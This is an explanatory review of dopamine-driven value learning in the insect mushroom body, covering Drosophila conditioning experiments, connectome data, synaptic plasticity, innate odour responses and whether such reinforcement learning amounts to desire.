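# Dopamine and value learning in the insect mushroom body, and whether such learning amounts to desire

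## The fly's mushroom body, reinforcement learning and the question of desire

The mushroom bodies are structures in the insect brain, one in each hemisphere, where smells and other sensory cues acquire learned value. A fruit fly (*Drosophila melanogaster*) that finds sugar while smelling an odour will later move towards that odour. Much of the change behind this occurs in the mushroom body, at synapses that dopamine can weaken. Neuroscientists have mapped the circuit synapse by synapse and can switch many of its neurons on with light. They often describe it in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward. A further question is whether such a circuit gives an animal, or an artificial agent built on the same principles, real desires or only reward-driven control. Reward-driven control here means behaviour that past reward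 has shaped without any state that qualifies as a desire.

### A hungry fly and two odours

The standard experiment uses a T-maze, a small apparatus with a training tube and two arms. Experimenters first keep flies on plain agar, without food, for 20 hours. The flies then smell odour B for one minute in a tube with wet filter paper, and odour A for another minute with paper that carries a saturated sugar solution. Finally, in complete darkness, they have two minutes to enter an arm that smells of A or an arm that smells of B. Neither arm contains sugar. *Sequential formation of Drosophila circuit asymmetry via prolonged structural plasticity* reports these timings, and other laboratories vary them.

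In practice, experimenters train and test flies in groups. Okray, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila*, recommend about 100 flies per group. The group's score is the number of flies in the A arm minus the number in the B arm, divided by the total. If 75 flies out of 100 choose A, the score is 0.5. The usual odours are two chemicals, 3-octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol, at concentrations between which untrained flies split about evenly. Experimenters also alternate which odour is paired with sugar, so that a preference for one chemical is not mistaken for memory. A score of 0.5 does not show whether every fly acquired a moderate preference or some flies learned well and others hardly at all.

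About 150 projection neurons carry signals about odour A from the antennal lobe, the brain's first relay for smell, to the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's own small neurons. Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020), in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, put the number of Kenyon cells at roughly 2,000 in each hemisphere. Each takes input from six projection neurons on average and fires only when several of them are active together. Inhibition across the whole population reduces firing further, so any one odour activates only a small percentage of the cells. Odour B activates a largely different set, so the fly can learn something about A without learning the same thing about B.

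The Kenyon cells pass their activity to a much smaller number of output neurons (MBONs), which carry it to the rest of the brain. When researchers artificially activate individual output neurons, some make flies approach and others make them retreat. Sugar signals arrive by a separate route, through dopamine neurons (DANs), most of them in the PAM cluster. Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025), in *From perception to valence*, identified a pair of neurons in this route that give sweet taste its positive valence, the attractive quality shown by approach, and convey the signal to the mushroom body.

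The mushroom body has 15 zones, or compartments. Each type of dopamine neuron releases dopamine in a particular compartment, which the branches of particular output neurons also fill. If a Kenyon cell fires and dopamine then arrives in a compartment, the synapse from that cell onto the compartment's output neuron usually weakens. The dopamine neurons that respond to sugar act mainly on output neurons that favour avoidance. After training, odour A therefore drives avoidance less than before, while its drive towards approach remains. At this level, the fly learns to approach A largely by losing a tendency to avoid it.

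Electric shock has the opposite effect, mostly through a second cluster, PPL1, whose dopamine weakens the input to neurons that favour approach. Experimenters can replace both sugar and shock by activating the right dopamine neurons. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* summarises earlier work in which flies that smelled an odour while their PAM neurons fired were afterwards attracted to it. Neuroscientists therefore describe the dopamine as a teaching signal, one that alters synapses and so changes later responses.

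### What the words of reinforcement learning refer to in a fly

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The *reward* is a number, positive or negative, that scores what has just happened. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state, or from each action in a state, onward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of ten per cent per step, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the value of the present state.

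Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*, map these terms onto the mushroom body. The pattern of active Kenyon cells represents the state. The activity of the output neurons represents predicted value, which the fly stores in the strengths of the synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons. Dopamine neurons deliver the reward. The policy corresponds to whatever combines the output neurons' activity and turns it into movement, mostly further downstream.

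Whether the fly's learning is model-free or model-based also matters for the question of desire. A *model-free* learner stores only values or tendencies to act. A *model-based* learner stores what leads to what, and works out values from that knowledge when it needs them. If training leaves only a set of weaker synapses, the fly is a model-free learner, because those synapses record that odour A was good but not that the reward was sugar. A model-based fly would retain a link from odour A to sugar, along with some separate measure of what sugar is worth to it now.

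Lochner and colleagues point out that odour training is not a full reinforcement-learning problem. The fly's actions change nothing during training, because the experimenter decides which odour comes next and whether sugar comes with it. The fly therefore has no long-run total of reward to maximise, and "value" means only a prediction of the reward that comes with the odour. To test whether insects learn value in the fuller sense, Lochner and colleagues propose tethering one on a treadmill in a virtual world where its own steps determine what it sees and where rewards occur. If insects do learn value in that sense, some dopamine neurons should become more active in places near a reward as well as at the reward itself.

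In the simplest account of the fly, dopamine neurons signal the reward itself, whereas the algorithms that Lochner and colleagues have in mind learn from a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted. Li and colleagues found extensive connections from output neurons back to dopamine neurons. These connections could supply the prediction needed to calculate the error, but they don't establish that the fly calculates it.

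"Reward" is also ambiguous. It can mean the sugar or the dopamine signal that sugar causes, and one can occur without the other, as when a laboratory triggers the signal with light instead of sugar. Different reward-related dopamine neurons also represent different events, so the signal is not a single number. The events listed in *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* (Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues, 2023) include sweet taste, nutrient value, water, courtship in males and the absence of an expected punishment.

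It is least clear whether the fly learns a value or a policy. A weaker synapse onto an output neuron that promotes avoidance could mean that the fly predicts a better outcome from odour A, or only that it has a weaker habit of turning away from it. Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, rules out a simple link between the odour and the fly's response to sugar, because the fly eats sugar but does not try to eat the odour; it turns and moves along the gradient of the smell. The odour could instead be linked to this particular steering behaviour, or to an abstract value that could guide different behaviours according to the fly's needs. Webb reports that the value interpretation is becoming dominant. Some of the anatomy fits the steering interpretation better, since Li and colleagues found at least five types of output neuron with strong direct connections to the descending neurons that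 drive movement. The circuit has 15 compartments and may well form both kinds of link.

### From octopamine in bees to dopamine in flies

The idea that particular neurons stand for reward in an insect brain came from honeybees, in which the chemical was octopamine, a relative of noradrenaline, rather than dopamine. A bee extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when sugar touches its antennae. After several pairings of an odour with sugar, many bees extend it to the odour alone. Hammer (1993), in *An identified neuron mediates the unconditioned stimulus in associative olfactory learning*, traced the sugar's role in this learning to one octopamine-releasing cell, VUMmx1. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* describes the neuron as responding to sugar with long-lasting excitation and branching into the antennal lobes, the mushroom bodies and the lateral horns, another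 pair of odour centres. When Hammer made the cell fire artificially in place of the sugar, the bee still learned the odour.

Theorists soon built a model bee around this neuron. *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, presented an early version, and Montague and colleagues published a fuller one in *Nature* in 1995. In the early version, a single unit receives a nectar signal through a fixed connection and colour signals from flowers through adjustable ones. When the model bee lands, the unit's output equals the nectar the bee finds minus the nectar predicted from the flower's colour, and this difference adjusts the connection for that colour. In flight, the same unit's output can bias steering towards the colour linked to more nectar.

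The test case was an experiment on bumblebees by the ecologist L. A. Real and colleagues. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest held none, so both colours averaged 2 microlitres per flower. The bees made 85% of their visits to blue, and the model bee made 83%. When the experimenters swapped the colours, visits to blue fell to 23% for the real bees and 20% for the model. The model reproduces the bees' apparent preference for a sure thing without representing risk. It weights recent flowers heavily, and its nectar signal levels off as volume grows, so the signal for 6 microlitres is less than three times the signal for 2.

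The model was less convincing as an account of the brain. Webb notes that the 1995 version matches no specific wiring in the mushroom body. The idea that VUMmx1 responds less to a reward the bee expects was also largely a hypothesis. Webb found only one example recording, in a later review, with no clear published source.

The account of reward chemistry in fruit flies changed in 2012, when Burke, Huetteroth and colleagues showed in *Layered reward signalling through octopamine and dopamine in Drosophila* that octopamine supports only short-term memory of reward, and needs dopamine neurons even for that. Three years later, *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila* described flies that cannot make octopamine but still form a memory of nutritious sugar. This evidence suggests that octopamine conveys sweetness to some of the dopamine neurons, while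 the food value of sugar reaches the mushroom body without octopamine.

This can't be assumed to hold for all insects. In *Roles of Octopamine and Dopamine Neurons for Mediating Appetitive and Aversive Signals*, Mizunami and Matsumoto (2017) argue that the older division of labour holds in crickets, with octopamine signalling reward and dopamine signalling punishment. Gene silencing supports their view. In *Roles of OA1 octopamine receptor and Dop1 dopamine receptor*, crickets with less of one dopamine receptor learned poorly from punishment but normally from reward.

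According to Virginia Tech's *What can honey bee brain chemistry teach us about human learning?* (2026), Montague's laboratory, which first modelled the bee, spent years measuring brain chemicals in human patients and then adapted its electrodes to bees. In *Octopamine and tyramine dynamics predict learning rate phenotypes during associative conditioning*, Sands, Lei and colleagues (2026) recorded four chemicals at once in 18 bees, ten of which learned after three to eight pairings of odour and sugar. The balance between octopamine and its precursor tyramine predicted how fast each of the ten would learn, while the balance between dopamine and serotonin did not. The sample is small and the electrodes were in the antennal lobe, so the result is weak evidence about dopamine in the bee's mushroom body. The predictive signal also appeared when the bees first smelled the odour, before they received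 any sugar, which suggests that it reflects readiness to learn more than reward.

### Why approach does not settle the matter

At least three views of desire can be applied to the fly. On a dispositional view, an animal desires something if it has a standing tendency to bring it about. On the reward theory, an animal desires something if its learning system treats it as a reward. On the most demanding view, an animal desires an outcome only if it acts in order to bring about that outcome, and does so because of the outcome's current value to it.

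The hungry fly's choice of odour A doesn't settle whether it meets any of these standards for desire. Suppose training has taught one fly only to turn up the gradient whenever it smells A. A second fly has stored a value for A with no record of where the value came from. A third has learned that A goes with sugar, and it heads for A because it is hungry and sugar is food. All three enter the same arm and add the same amount to the group's score, but only the third could meet the most demanding standard. Even the dispositional view, which looks easiest to satisfy, requires more than the choice itself, because the arm holds an odour and no sugar, and a tendency to approach a smell does not by itself amount to a tendency to get food.

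Under the reward theory, how the fly came to choose A matters more than the choice itself. A fly that hatched with a liking for A would choose the same arm without having learned anything from reward. The evidence for desire in the trained fly is the dopamine signal during training and the change it made at the synapses. Whether such a signal is enough for "treating as a reward" depends on how much the theory requires of a learning system.

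Richer behaviour is weaker evidence of desire than one might expect. Jovanoski and colleagues trained flies to associate odour A with sugar, then gave them the choice of arms again, with 90-volt shocks in the arm that smelled of A. The flies increasingly avoided that arm as the test lengthened from 15 seconds to 60. They may have been weighing food against pain, but two opposed tendencies, to approach the odour and to escape the shock, would produce the same result without any estimate of the sugar's value. Hunger raises the same difficulty. A fed fly that ignores A may know that A means sugar and have no use for sugar, but a full stomach could equally suppress every learned approach to food odours, whatever the food was.

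To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to wait until after training to change the sugar's value to the fly, and then test whether the fly's response to odour A has changed before it encounters the odour and the altered sugar together.

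## What wiring maps and synapse recordings show about learning

A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons form synapses with which others, and how many synapses each pair shares. Li and colleagues analysed a map of about 22,500 neurons, made from electron microscope images of part of one adult female fly's brain. About 2,600 of these neurons have branches in the mushroom body. Thousands more receive strong input from its output neurons or send input to its dopamine neurons. About a third of the neurons in the central brain belong to the mushroom body circuit or connect to it directly.

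### From 1,927 Kenyon cells to 34 types of output neuron

The right mushroom body of this fly contains 1,927 Kenyon cells. Their axons run side by side through a set of lobes, and anatomists sort the cells into three classes by the lobes they enter: 701 γ cells, 337 α′/β′ cells and 889 α/β cells. The branches of dopamine neurons and output neurons cross these axons at intervals, dividing the lobes into the 15 compartments. Compartment names give the lobe and the position, so γ4 is the fourth compartment of the γ lobe. Most research concerns smell, but about 8% of the Kenyon cells receive mainly visual input, and a few receive mainly temperature information.

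Li and colleagues list 34 types of output neuron. Twenty have all their input branches inside the lobes. The other 14, most of them unknown before this map, also collect input from outside, so they can combine what the Kenyon cells carry with other information. Li and colleagues also count 158 dopamine neurons. The PPL1 cluster has six types, each with one cell per hemisphere, whose branches spread widely through its compartment. The PAM cluster has 15 types, with 3 to 26 cells each, and each cell fills only part of a compartment. The reward side of the circuit (PAM) could therefore make finer distinctions than the punishment side (PPL1).

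The larva has most of the adult's cell types but fewer copies of each. A newly hatched larva has about 110 Kenyon cells in each hemisphere, which makes its circuit much easier to trace in full.

Nearly 2,000 Kenyon cells converge on a few dozen output neurons. Each output neuron adds up input from many Kenyon cells, so it is hard to tell from its activity which odour is present. Learning can still be specific to an odour because so few Kenyon cells respond to each one. If 5% of the cells respond to odour A, that is about 96 cells. If another 5%, drawn at random, respond to odour B, the two sets share only about five cells. Learning about A then leaves nearly all the synapses of the cells that respond to B unchanged. If each odour activated half the cells, learning about A would change half of those synapses.

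Output neurons differ in how much of this pattern reaches them. One type receives input from 1,694 Kenyon cells and another from only 122. If 5% of Kenyon cells were active and evenly spread, the first would have about 85 active inputs and the second about six. Li and colleagues point out that such differences can affect how many memories a compartment holds and how specific they are.

The inputs to the Kenyon cells are also not quite random. Li and colleagues compared the real connections with shuffled versions and found that some classes of Kenyon cell favour particular odour channels. This modest bias slightly reduces the range of patterns available for telling arbitrary odours apart.

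### Dopamine with or just after an odour

A wiring map made from one preserved brain cannot show a synapse changing, so researchers have to record an output neuron's response before and after learning. Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, did this with electrical recordings in living flies. They presented an odour while activating particular dopamine neurons, in place of a real punishment, and measured how strongly an output neuron responded to the odour afterwards.

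After the pairing, the trained odour drove the output neuron much less. Glenn Turner, the senior author, put the average fall in synaptic strength at around 80%, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *First direct evidence for synaptic plasticity in fruit fly brain*. The same pairing also made the flies learn. The synapses weakened only when the odour and the dopamine came in the right order, and only in the compartments where the dopamine was released. Other odours also lost some of their effect, to the extent that they activated the same Kenyon cells as the trained odour. This overlap also accounted for how far the flies generalised from one odour to another.

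When an odour makes Kenyon cells fire, calcium enters their terminals all along the lobes. Within a compartment, dopamine reaches the terminals of both active and inactive Kenyon cells, but only the active cells' synapses weaken. A Kenyon cell's axon passes through several compartments, so its synapses can weaken in one and stay unchanged in the next.

The simplest version of this rule is an equation:

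Δw = −η × k × d

Here Δw is the change in a synapse's strength, k is the activity of the Kenyon cell, d is the amount of dopamine and η is a learning rate. If k or d is zero, the synapse does not change. The rule does not include the output neuron's activity, unlike Hebbian learning, in which a synapse changes when the neurons on both sides of it fire together. Webb cites experiments in which flies formed memories even when the output neurons were inactive. In locusts, however, the relative timing of spikes in Kenyon cells and output neurons does alter the synapses between them. She concludes that the actual learning rule, or rules, remains an open question.

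The equation is also too simple at the scale of single synapses. Several kinds of evidence suggest that the weakening occurs on the Kenyon cell's side, probably because the cell releases less transmitter. But *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* found that calcium signals grew in some boutons (the small swellings where an axon forms synapses) and shrank in others, even along the same axon. The direction depended on the size of the initial response. An output neuron's response can therefore fall on average even if the synapses that feed it change in quite different ways.

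### Dopamine just before an odour

The equation leaves out timing, which can reverse the effect. Handler (2019), in *Dopamine and the Temporal Dependence of Learning and Memory*, studied this in brains removed from the fly, where she could time each input precisely. She applied a pulse of acetylcholine to the input branches of the Kenyon cells in place of an odour. To activate dopamine neurons of the PAM cluster, she gave them a channel that ATP opens, then applied ATP. A fluorescent calcium sensor in the γ4 output neuron showed how strongly the Kenyon cells drove that neuron.

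When the dopamine neurons fired at the same time as the Kenyon cells, or half a second later, the output neuron's response weakened. When they fired 1.2 seconds earlier, it strengthened. With a gap of six seconds, it changed very little. One pairing was enough to change the response. The weakening faded over about ten minutes, but a single pairing in the opposite order could reverse it at once and push the response above its starting level. Likewise, after strengthening, one pairing in the other order could push the response below its starting level.

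These measurements are limited because the sensor records calcium in the output neuron, which reflects synaptic strength only indirectly, and because a pulse of acetylcholine probably activates more Kenyon cells than an odour does. Handler's experiments in whole flies make both problems less worrying. In seven tethered flies, the γ2 output neuron responded more weakly to an odour after training in which the odour began half a second before electric shocks to the abdomen. It responded more strongly if the shocks had come three seconds before the odour. In another test, with only three flies, the γ4 output neuron changed its response to a paired odour but not to an unpaired one.

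The two directions of change depend on different dopamine receptors. DopR1 contributes to weakening by raising levels of a signalling molecule, cyclic AMP, inside the Kenyon cell. DopR2 contributes to strengthening by releasing calcium from the cell's internal stores when dopamine comes before the odour. In flies without one of the receptors, the synapses could change in only one direction. Researchers have long thought that one version of the enzyme that makes cyclic AMP, encoded by the *rutabaga* gene, detects when an odour and dopamine occur together, yet Handler found that a *rutabaga* mutation had only a minor effect on these synaptic changes.

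The flies' behaviour reversed in the same way. Handler measured how far flies walked upwind in a stream of air carrying the smell of apple cider vinegar. The flies became more attracted to the odour if PAM neurons fired just after it began, and less attracted if the neurons fired first. PPL1 neurons had the opposite effects, so an odour that came just after the punishment signal became more attractive. In another experiment, a single one-second burst of PAM activity came between two odours. The flies then moved further upwind in the first odour and less far in the second, and swapping the odours on the next trial reversed both changes.

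The same burst of PAM dopamine makes an odour that came before it attractive and an odour that came after it less attractive. This complicates the label "reward signal", because the burst by itself does not assign a positive value to whatever is present. The difference is useful to an animal if an odour that arrives after sugar tends to mark the end of a meal.

Handler also recorded from the γ4 output neuron while flies walked on a ball in a virtual stream of odour. Across eight flies and 27 rounds of training, larger falls in the neuron's response correlated with larger increases in upwind movement. But the activated dopamine neurons reach several compartments, and Handler found similar synaptic changes in γ5, so γ4, γ5 or several compartments together could have driven the behaviour.

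Handler cites earlier work in which strong or prolonged dopamine release, without any odour, strengthened the connection from Kenyon cells to output neurons. This fits poorly with the standard prediction-error account. Webb notes that, on that account, a reward that arrives without a cue should not change the cue's value.

### How a weaker synapse produces approach

Reward training produces approach because it weakens the input to output neurons that favour avoidance. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* reports that activating output neurons with light generally had the opposite effect on behaviour to the memory formed in the same compartment. Activating output neurons in compartments that store memories of punishment attracted flies, while activating those that release glutamate, which lie in compartments that store memories of reward, repelled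 them.

Suppose that odour A drives an approach neuron and an avoidance neuron by 10 units each, and that the fly acts on the difference. Before training the difference is 0, so the fly has no preference. Sugar then triggers dopamine release in the avoidance neuron's compartment, which weakens the synapses from A's Kenyon cells onto that neuron by 80%. Odour A now drives the avoidance neuron by 2 units and the approach neuron still by 10, so the difference is +8 and the fly approaches.

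The effect on other odours depends on how many Kenyon cells they share with A. If 5% of the cells that respond to odour B also respond to A, B's drive to the avoidance neuron falls by 4%, from 10 to 9.6, and the fly gains a barely measurable preference for B. If an odour shared half its cells with A, its drive would fall by 40%, and the fly would gain a preference of +4 for it. If dopamine had instead arrived before A and strengthened the synapses by half, A would drive avoidance by 15 units, and the difference of −5 would make the fly turn away.

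If the fly later smells A with a shock, and the synapses onto the approach neuron also weaken by 80%, both neurons receive 2 units and the difference returns to 0. The fly then chooses as if it had never been trained, although its synapses hold traces of both the sugar and the shock.

Li and colleagues found that output neurons connect with one another in several layers and converge on many shared targets, some of which also receive unlearned odour signals from the lateral horn, so their signals don't feed into a single subtraction. How these connections combine the memories from 15 compartments is unknown. Still, Owald, Felsenberg and colleagues (2015) came close to testing the central step in *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior*. They blocked a group of glutamate-releasing output neurons in untrained flies, which then approached odours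 they would otherwise have avoided. Removing an avoidance signal was therefore enough to produce approach without sugar or learning.

The location of a weakened synapse may also preserve some information about the kind of reward that caused the change, because different rewards activate partly different dopamine neurons. A later circuit could in principle give more weight to compartments linked to water when the fly is thirsty. The fly would then be using more than a single stored value, but it would not need to represent water as the outcome of approaching the odour.

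### Feedback from output neurons to dopamine neurons

Li and colleagues found connections from output neurons back to dopamine neurons, both within and between compartments. In the larva, Eschbach and colleagues (2020) traced the neurons upstream of the dopamine neurons and found many that carry feedback from output neurons, including some that link the reward and punishment systems.

An output neuron's response to an odour already reflects past learning. If that response influences a dopamine neuron through these connections, what the fly has learned can affect what it learns next. If the connections have the right signs and strengths, the loop could compute a reward prediction error.

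The example of odour A, where training reduced the avoidance neuron's response from 10 units to 2, shows how. Suppose that this neuron excites the dopamine neuron that signals sugar, and that sugar itself adds 6 units of activity to the dopamine neuron. If we measure dopamine activity relative to its level when an untrained fly smells A without sugar, the first sugar produces a signal of 6. After training, the avoidance neuron's response is 8 units lower. If each lost unit removes 0.75 units of dopamine activity, the total loss is 6, which cancels the sugar's effect. The expected sugar now produces a signal of 0, and the odour without sugar produces −6, as a prediction error requires.

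The result depends on the strength and sign of the connection from the output neuron to the dopamine neuron. If each lost unit of drive removed only 0.25 units of signal, the loss would be 2 and the expected sugar would still produce a signal of 4. Learning would then shrink the teaching signal without turning it into a true prediction error. If the output neuron inhibited the dopamine neuron, the loss of that inhibition would make the response to sugar grow with training. Webb also points out that the connection has to be excitatory for learning to limit itself, because pairing weakens the synapses.

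A wiring map is not enough to determine these values. The number of synapses between two neurons only roughly indicates how strong their connection is. The transmitter does not always show the sign, because glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly neuron depending on the receptor. Many connections also run through intermediate neurons, each of which can reverse the sign. The map itself depends on which connections researchers count. Li and colleagues found that the typical dopamine neuron had 31 input neurons when they counted only those that made at least five synapses onto it, and six when they required at least ten.

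Dopamine also acts beyond the synapses that a map records. Handler cites a wiring study in which only 6% of the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons received a direct synapse from a dopamine neuron. Dopamine would have to diffuse about two micrometres to reach the rest. A prediction based only on the direct synapses would therefore miss most of the places where learning can occur.

*Reciprocal synapses between mushroom body and dopamine neurons* reported that Kenyon cells form synapses on dopamine neurons, so the output neurons are not the only source of feedback. These synapses excite the dopamine neurons, and flies learn less well when the dopamine neurons have fewer receptors for the Kenyon cells' transmitter. This loop would tend to increase dopamine when an odour is present, whether or not the fly expects a reward. A dopamine neuron that responds to an odour might therefore be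 responding to a learned prediction, to this direct excitation or to both.

Simulations built on the wiring maps can test what such loops could compute, but the loops might serve other purposes in a living fly. Feedback could help to preserve a memory, or let learning about punishment alter later learning about reward. If the fly uses the loops to compute prediction errors, the dopamine neurons' response to sugar should fall as an odour comes to predict it, and their activity should drop below its usual level when the expected sugar is left out.

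## Innate and learned responses to odours in the lateral horn and mushroom body

The untrained fly in the worked example had no preference for or against odour A, but few real odours are neutral. Hungry flies approach vinegar and avoid carbon dioxide (CO2) without any training by an experimenter, so learning has to act on responses the fly already has. The textbook account assigns these unlearned responses to the lateral horn and learned ones to the mushroom body. If that is right, learned value might be only an adjustment to a set of reflexes. If both centres instead feed a single comparison that changes with the fly's needs, the case is stronger that the fly has a common evaluative state, which is closer to what we usually mean by desire.

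### Two routes out of the antennal lobe

The antennal lobe has 51 glomeruli, small clusters of synapses that each collect signals from one type of smell receptor. Li and colleagues found that projection neurons from all 51 extend to the lateral horn and the mushroom body, so both centres receive signals about the same odours. According to *Behavioral algorithms and neural mechanisms underlying odor-modulated locomotion in insects*, the lateral horn also receives input from inhibitory projection neurons and signals about taste, touch, temperature and vision.

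The two centres differ most in their wiring. Kenyon cells sample the projection neurons largely at random, so the cells that respond to vinegar in one fly have no exact counterparts in another. In the lateral horn, researchers can find the same neuron, with similar connections and responses, in different flies. The lateral horn has about 500 cell types, compared with 15 types of Kenyon cell. These differences fit the textbook division between innate and learned responses, because an inherited attraction to vinegar requires the vinegar signal to reach the same targets in every fly, whereas learning only requires each odour to activate a distinctive set of Kenyon cells.

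Much of the early evidence came from flies without a working mushroom body. Bräcker (2014), in *Neural circuits underlying CO2 behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, cites a 1994 experiment in which de Belle and Heisenberg destroyed the structure chemically. The flies could no longer learn about odours, but they still responded normally to some, such as benzaldehyde, without training. Researchers inferred that the lateral horn handled those responses, but *Functional and anatomical specificity in a higher olfactory centre* points out that some projection neurons go to neither centre, so a response that survives without the mushroom body could depend on a third region.

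Researchers could not directly test the lateral horn's role in unlearned behaviour until they had genetic tools to target its neurons. Varela, Gaspar and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance response to CO2 in the lateral horn*, found that flies need two sets of these neurons to avoid CO2 fully, but not to respond to the other odours tested. The lateral horn therefore contributes to unlearned behaviour.

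The mushroom body's side of the division also has exceptions. *Long-term memory is formed immediately without the need for protein synthesis-dependent consolidation* describes a memory of punishment, tied to the context of training, that flies can recall while their mushroom body neurons are silent. In *Independent insulin signaling modulators govern hot avoidance under different feeding states*, silencing mushroom body neurons reduced flies' unlearned avoidance of heat, whether or not they were hungry.

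### A memory that needs the lateral horn

The clearest link between the two centres is MBON-α2sc, an output neuron from the α2 compartment whose axon reaches the lateral horn. Earlier work had shown that it responds less to an odour after the fly learns to associate that odour with shock, and that flies need it to recall the memory. In *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers Is Required for Memory*, Dolan, Belliart-Guérin and colleagues (2018) identified a small group of lateral horn neurons that receive its signal, the PD2 neurons (PD2a1 and PD2b1 in the paper). In electron microscope images of one brain, all seven PD2 neurons found on the right side received synapses from MBON-α2sc.

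Dolan and colleagues tested what the PD2 neurons do by giving them a heat-sensitive protein that stops them from transmitting at 33°C. They trained flies with an odour and 60-volt shocks, then warmed the flies for the test. Silencing the neurons weakened memory immediately and three hours after training, and abolished memory a day after five spaced rounds of training. It did not affect how strongly untrained flies avoided the two odours used in the experiment. The PD2 neurons also responded less to the trained odour after training, as MBON-α2sc does.

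The PD2 neurons get most of their direct odour input from projection neurons that respond to food smells. When Dolan and colleagues silenced the PD2 neurons in hungry, untrained flies, the flies were no longer attracted to vinegar. The same few cells therefore contribute to both an unlearned attraction and a learned avoidance. Dolan and colleagues propose that the memory works by weakening a built-in drive to approach.

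Suppose odours A and B each drive avoidance by 6 units and approach by 4, for a total of −2. Both are mildly repellent, and flies in a T-maze split evenly between them. If shock training lowers A's approach drive to 3, its total falls to −3 and the flies choose B. They have learned to avoid A without acquiring a new avoidance response. A T-maze magnifies such small changes because the two odours start out equally unattractive. Dolan and colleagues accept that other tests might involve separate avoidance circuits.

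On this route, the learned signal affects responses to some odours much more than others. MBON-α2sc supplies only about 2.5% of the PD2 neurons' input synapses in the lateral horn, compared with 36% for projection neurons that each serve a single glomerulus. Silencing MBON-α2sc still reduced the PD2 neurons' responses to both training odours and to two attractive fruit odours, but not their response to vinegar. Dolan and colleagues suggest that evolution may have made approaching a reliable sign of food hard to reverse.

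This evidence concerns punishment, and flies can recall a memory of reward without MBON-α2sc, so the PD2 neurons may not explain how a sugar-trained fly combines its new attraction to odour A with its older responses. Similar links are common, however. *Neurogenetic dissection of the Drosophila lateral horn reveals major outputs* (Dolan, Frechter and colleagues, 2019) surveyed a large number of lateral horn cell types. A commentary on the survey, *Flies spring a surprise*, reports that about 30% of the lateral horn's output neurons interact with mushroom body neurons. None of the output neurons in the survey ran directly to the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of the spinal cord, so there is at least one further stage where innate and learned signals could meet.

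### Carbon dioxide, hunger and vinegar

CO2 is an ambiguous signal for a fly because both fermenting fruit and stressed flies give it off. Flies strongly avoid it in a T-maze, and this avoidance long appeared to be a simple reflex that did not require the mushroom body.

When Bräcker silenced all the Kenyon cells, fed flies and flies starved for 12 hours avoided CO2 as usual, but flies starved for 24 or 42 hours avoided it much less. Silencing had no consistent effect on starved flies' avoidance of 3-octanol, so hunger did not make the mushroom body necessary for avoiding every repellent smell.

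Bräcker proposes that two pathways produce CO2 avoidance, one through the lateral horn and one through the mushroom body, and that the lateral horn pathway is no longer enough in a starved fly. Bräcker also identified a type of projection neuron that responds to CO2 and runs to both centres. Silencing it abolished CO2 avoidance in starved flies and left it intact in fed ones. Because the neuron runs to both centres, this result can't show which branch matters.

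Bräcker let flies choose between plain air and a mixture of CO2 and vinegar, a food odour. Fed flies avoided the mixture, while starved flies overcame their aversion and approached it. Silencing the Kenyon cells made fed flies respond to the mixture as starved flies did, but did not change either group's response to vinegar alone. The mushroom body therefore seems to supply part of the aversion that keeps fed flies away from the mixture.

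Lewis (2016), in *A Neural Circuit for Resolving Sensory Conflict in Drosophila*, traced this aversion to particular cells by silencing different mushroom body neurons in 79 genetic lines of flies. Starved flies needed output neurons from the β′2 compartment to avoid CO2, and activating these neurons with light was enough to make flies retreat. PAM dopamine neurons that reach the same compartment responded to vinegar but not to CO2. Activating them reduced CO2 avoidance, and the β′2 output neurons responded less to CO2 mixed with vinegar than to CO2 alone. Lewis concludes that vinegar acts through dopamine to weaken the avoidance signal.

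The anatomy is the same as in learning, but the effect is immediate. To test whether it also lasts, Lewis exposed flies to CO2 and vinegar together for a minute, then measured their avoidance of CO2 alone three minutes later. He found no sign that this avoidance could be conditioned. Dopamine in this compartment can therefore change what a fly does now without teaching it anything about CO2, so a dopamine response to a food smell is not by itself evidence of learning.

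Hunger can also affect the mushroom body's output. *Innate and learned odor-guided behaviors utilize distinct molecular signaling pathways* reports that starvation changes untrained flies' avoidance of odours by strengthening the odour responses of another output neuron, the one from the γ2 and α′1 compartments. The Kenyon cells there released as much transmitter in starved flies as in fed ones, so the change must arise at a later step.

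*Drosophila mushroom bodies integrate hunger and satiety signals* describes a problem these findings raise. Learning can change the response to one odour without changing the response to most others. But if hunger changes the activity of dopamine neurons whatever the fly is smelling, it should make every odour more attractive, including those that have nothing to do with food. A food smell directly activates Lewis's dopamine neurons, which suggests a partial answer, though it does not explain why hunger makes flies depend on the mushroom body to avoid CO2 but not octanol.

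### Biased reflexes or a common comparison

All this evidence fits two different accounts of what drives the fly's behaviour. In the first, the fly has a collection of separate reflexes, such as approaching vinegar and retreating from CO2. Hunger strengthens some and weakens others, and learning adds a bias, but no state of the fly represents how good or bad an option is overall. In the second, innate and learned signals combine into a single estimate of how worthwhile an option is, with each signal weighted according to the fly's needs. This estimate guides whatever the fly does next.

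Bräcker favours an account closer to the second. He argues that if vinegar and CO2 each had a fixed value, fed and starved flies would make the same choice about the mixture. They do not, so the fly may be valuing approach for the food it is likely to bring and avoidance for the likely escape from danger. He also notes that hunger might instead just switch control between two systems that each respond to a stimulus in a fixed way, and his experiments cannot rule this out.

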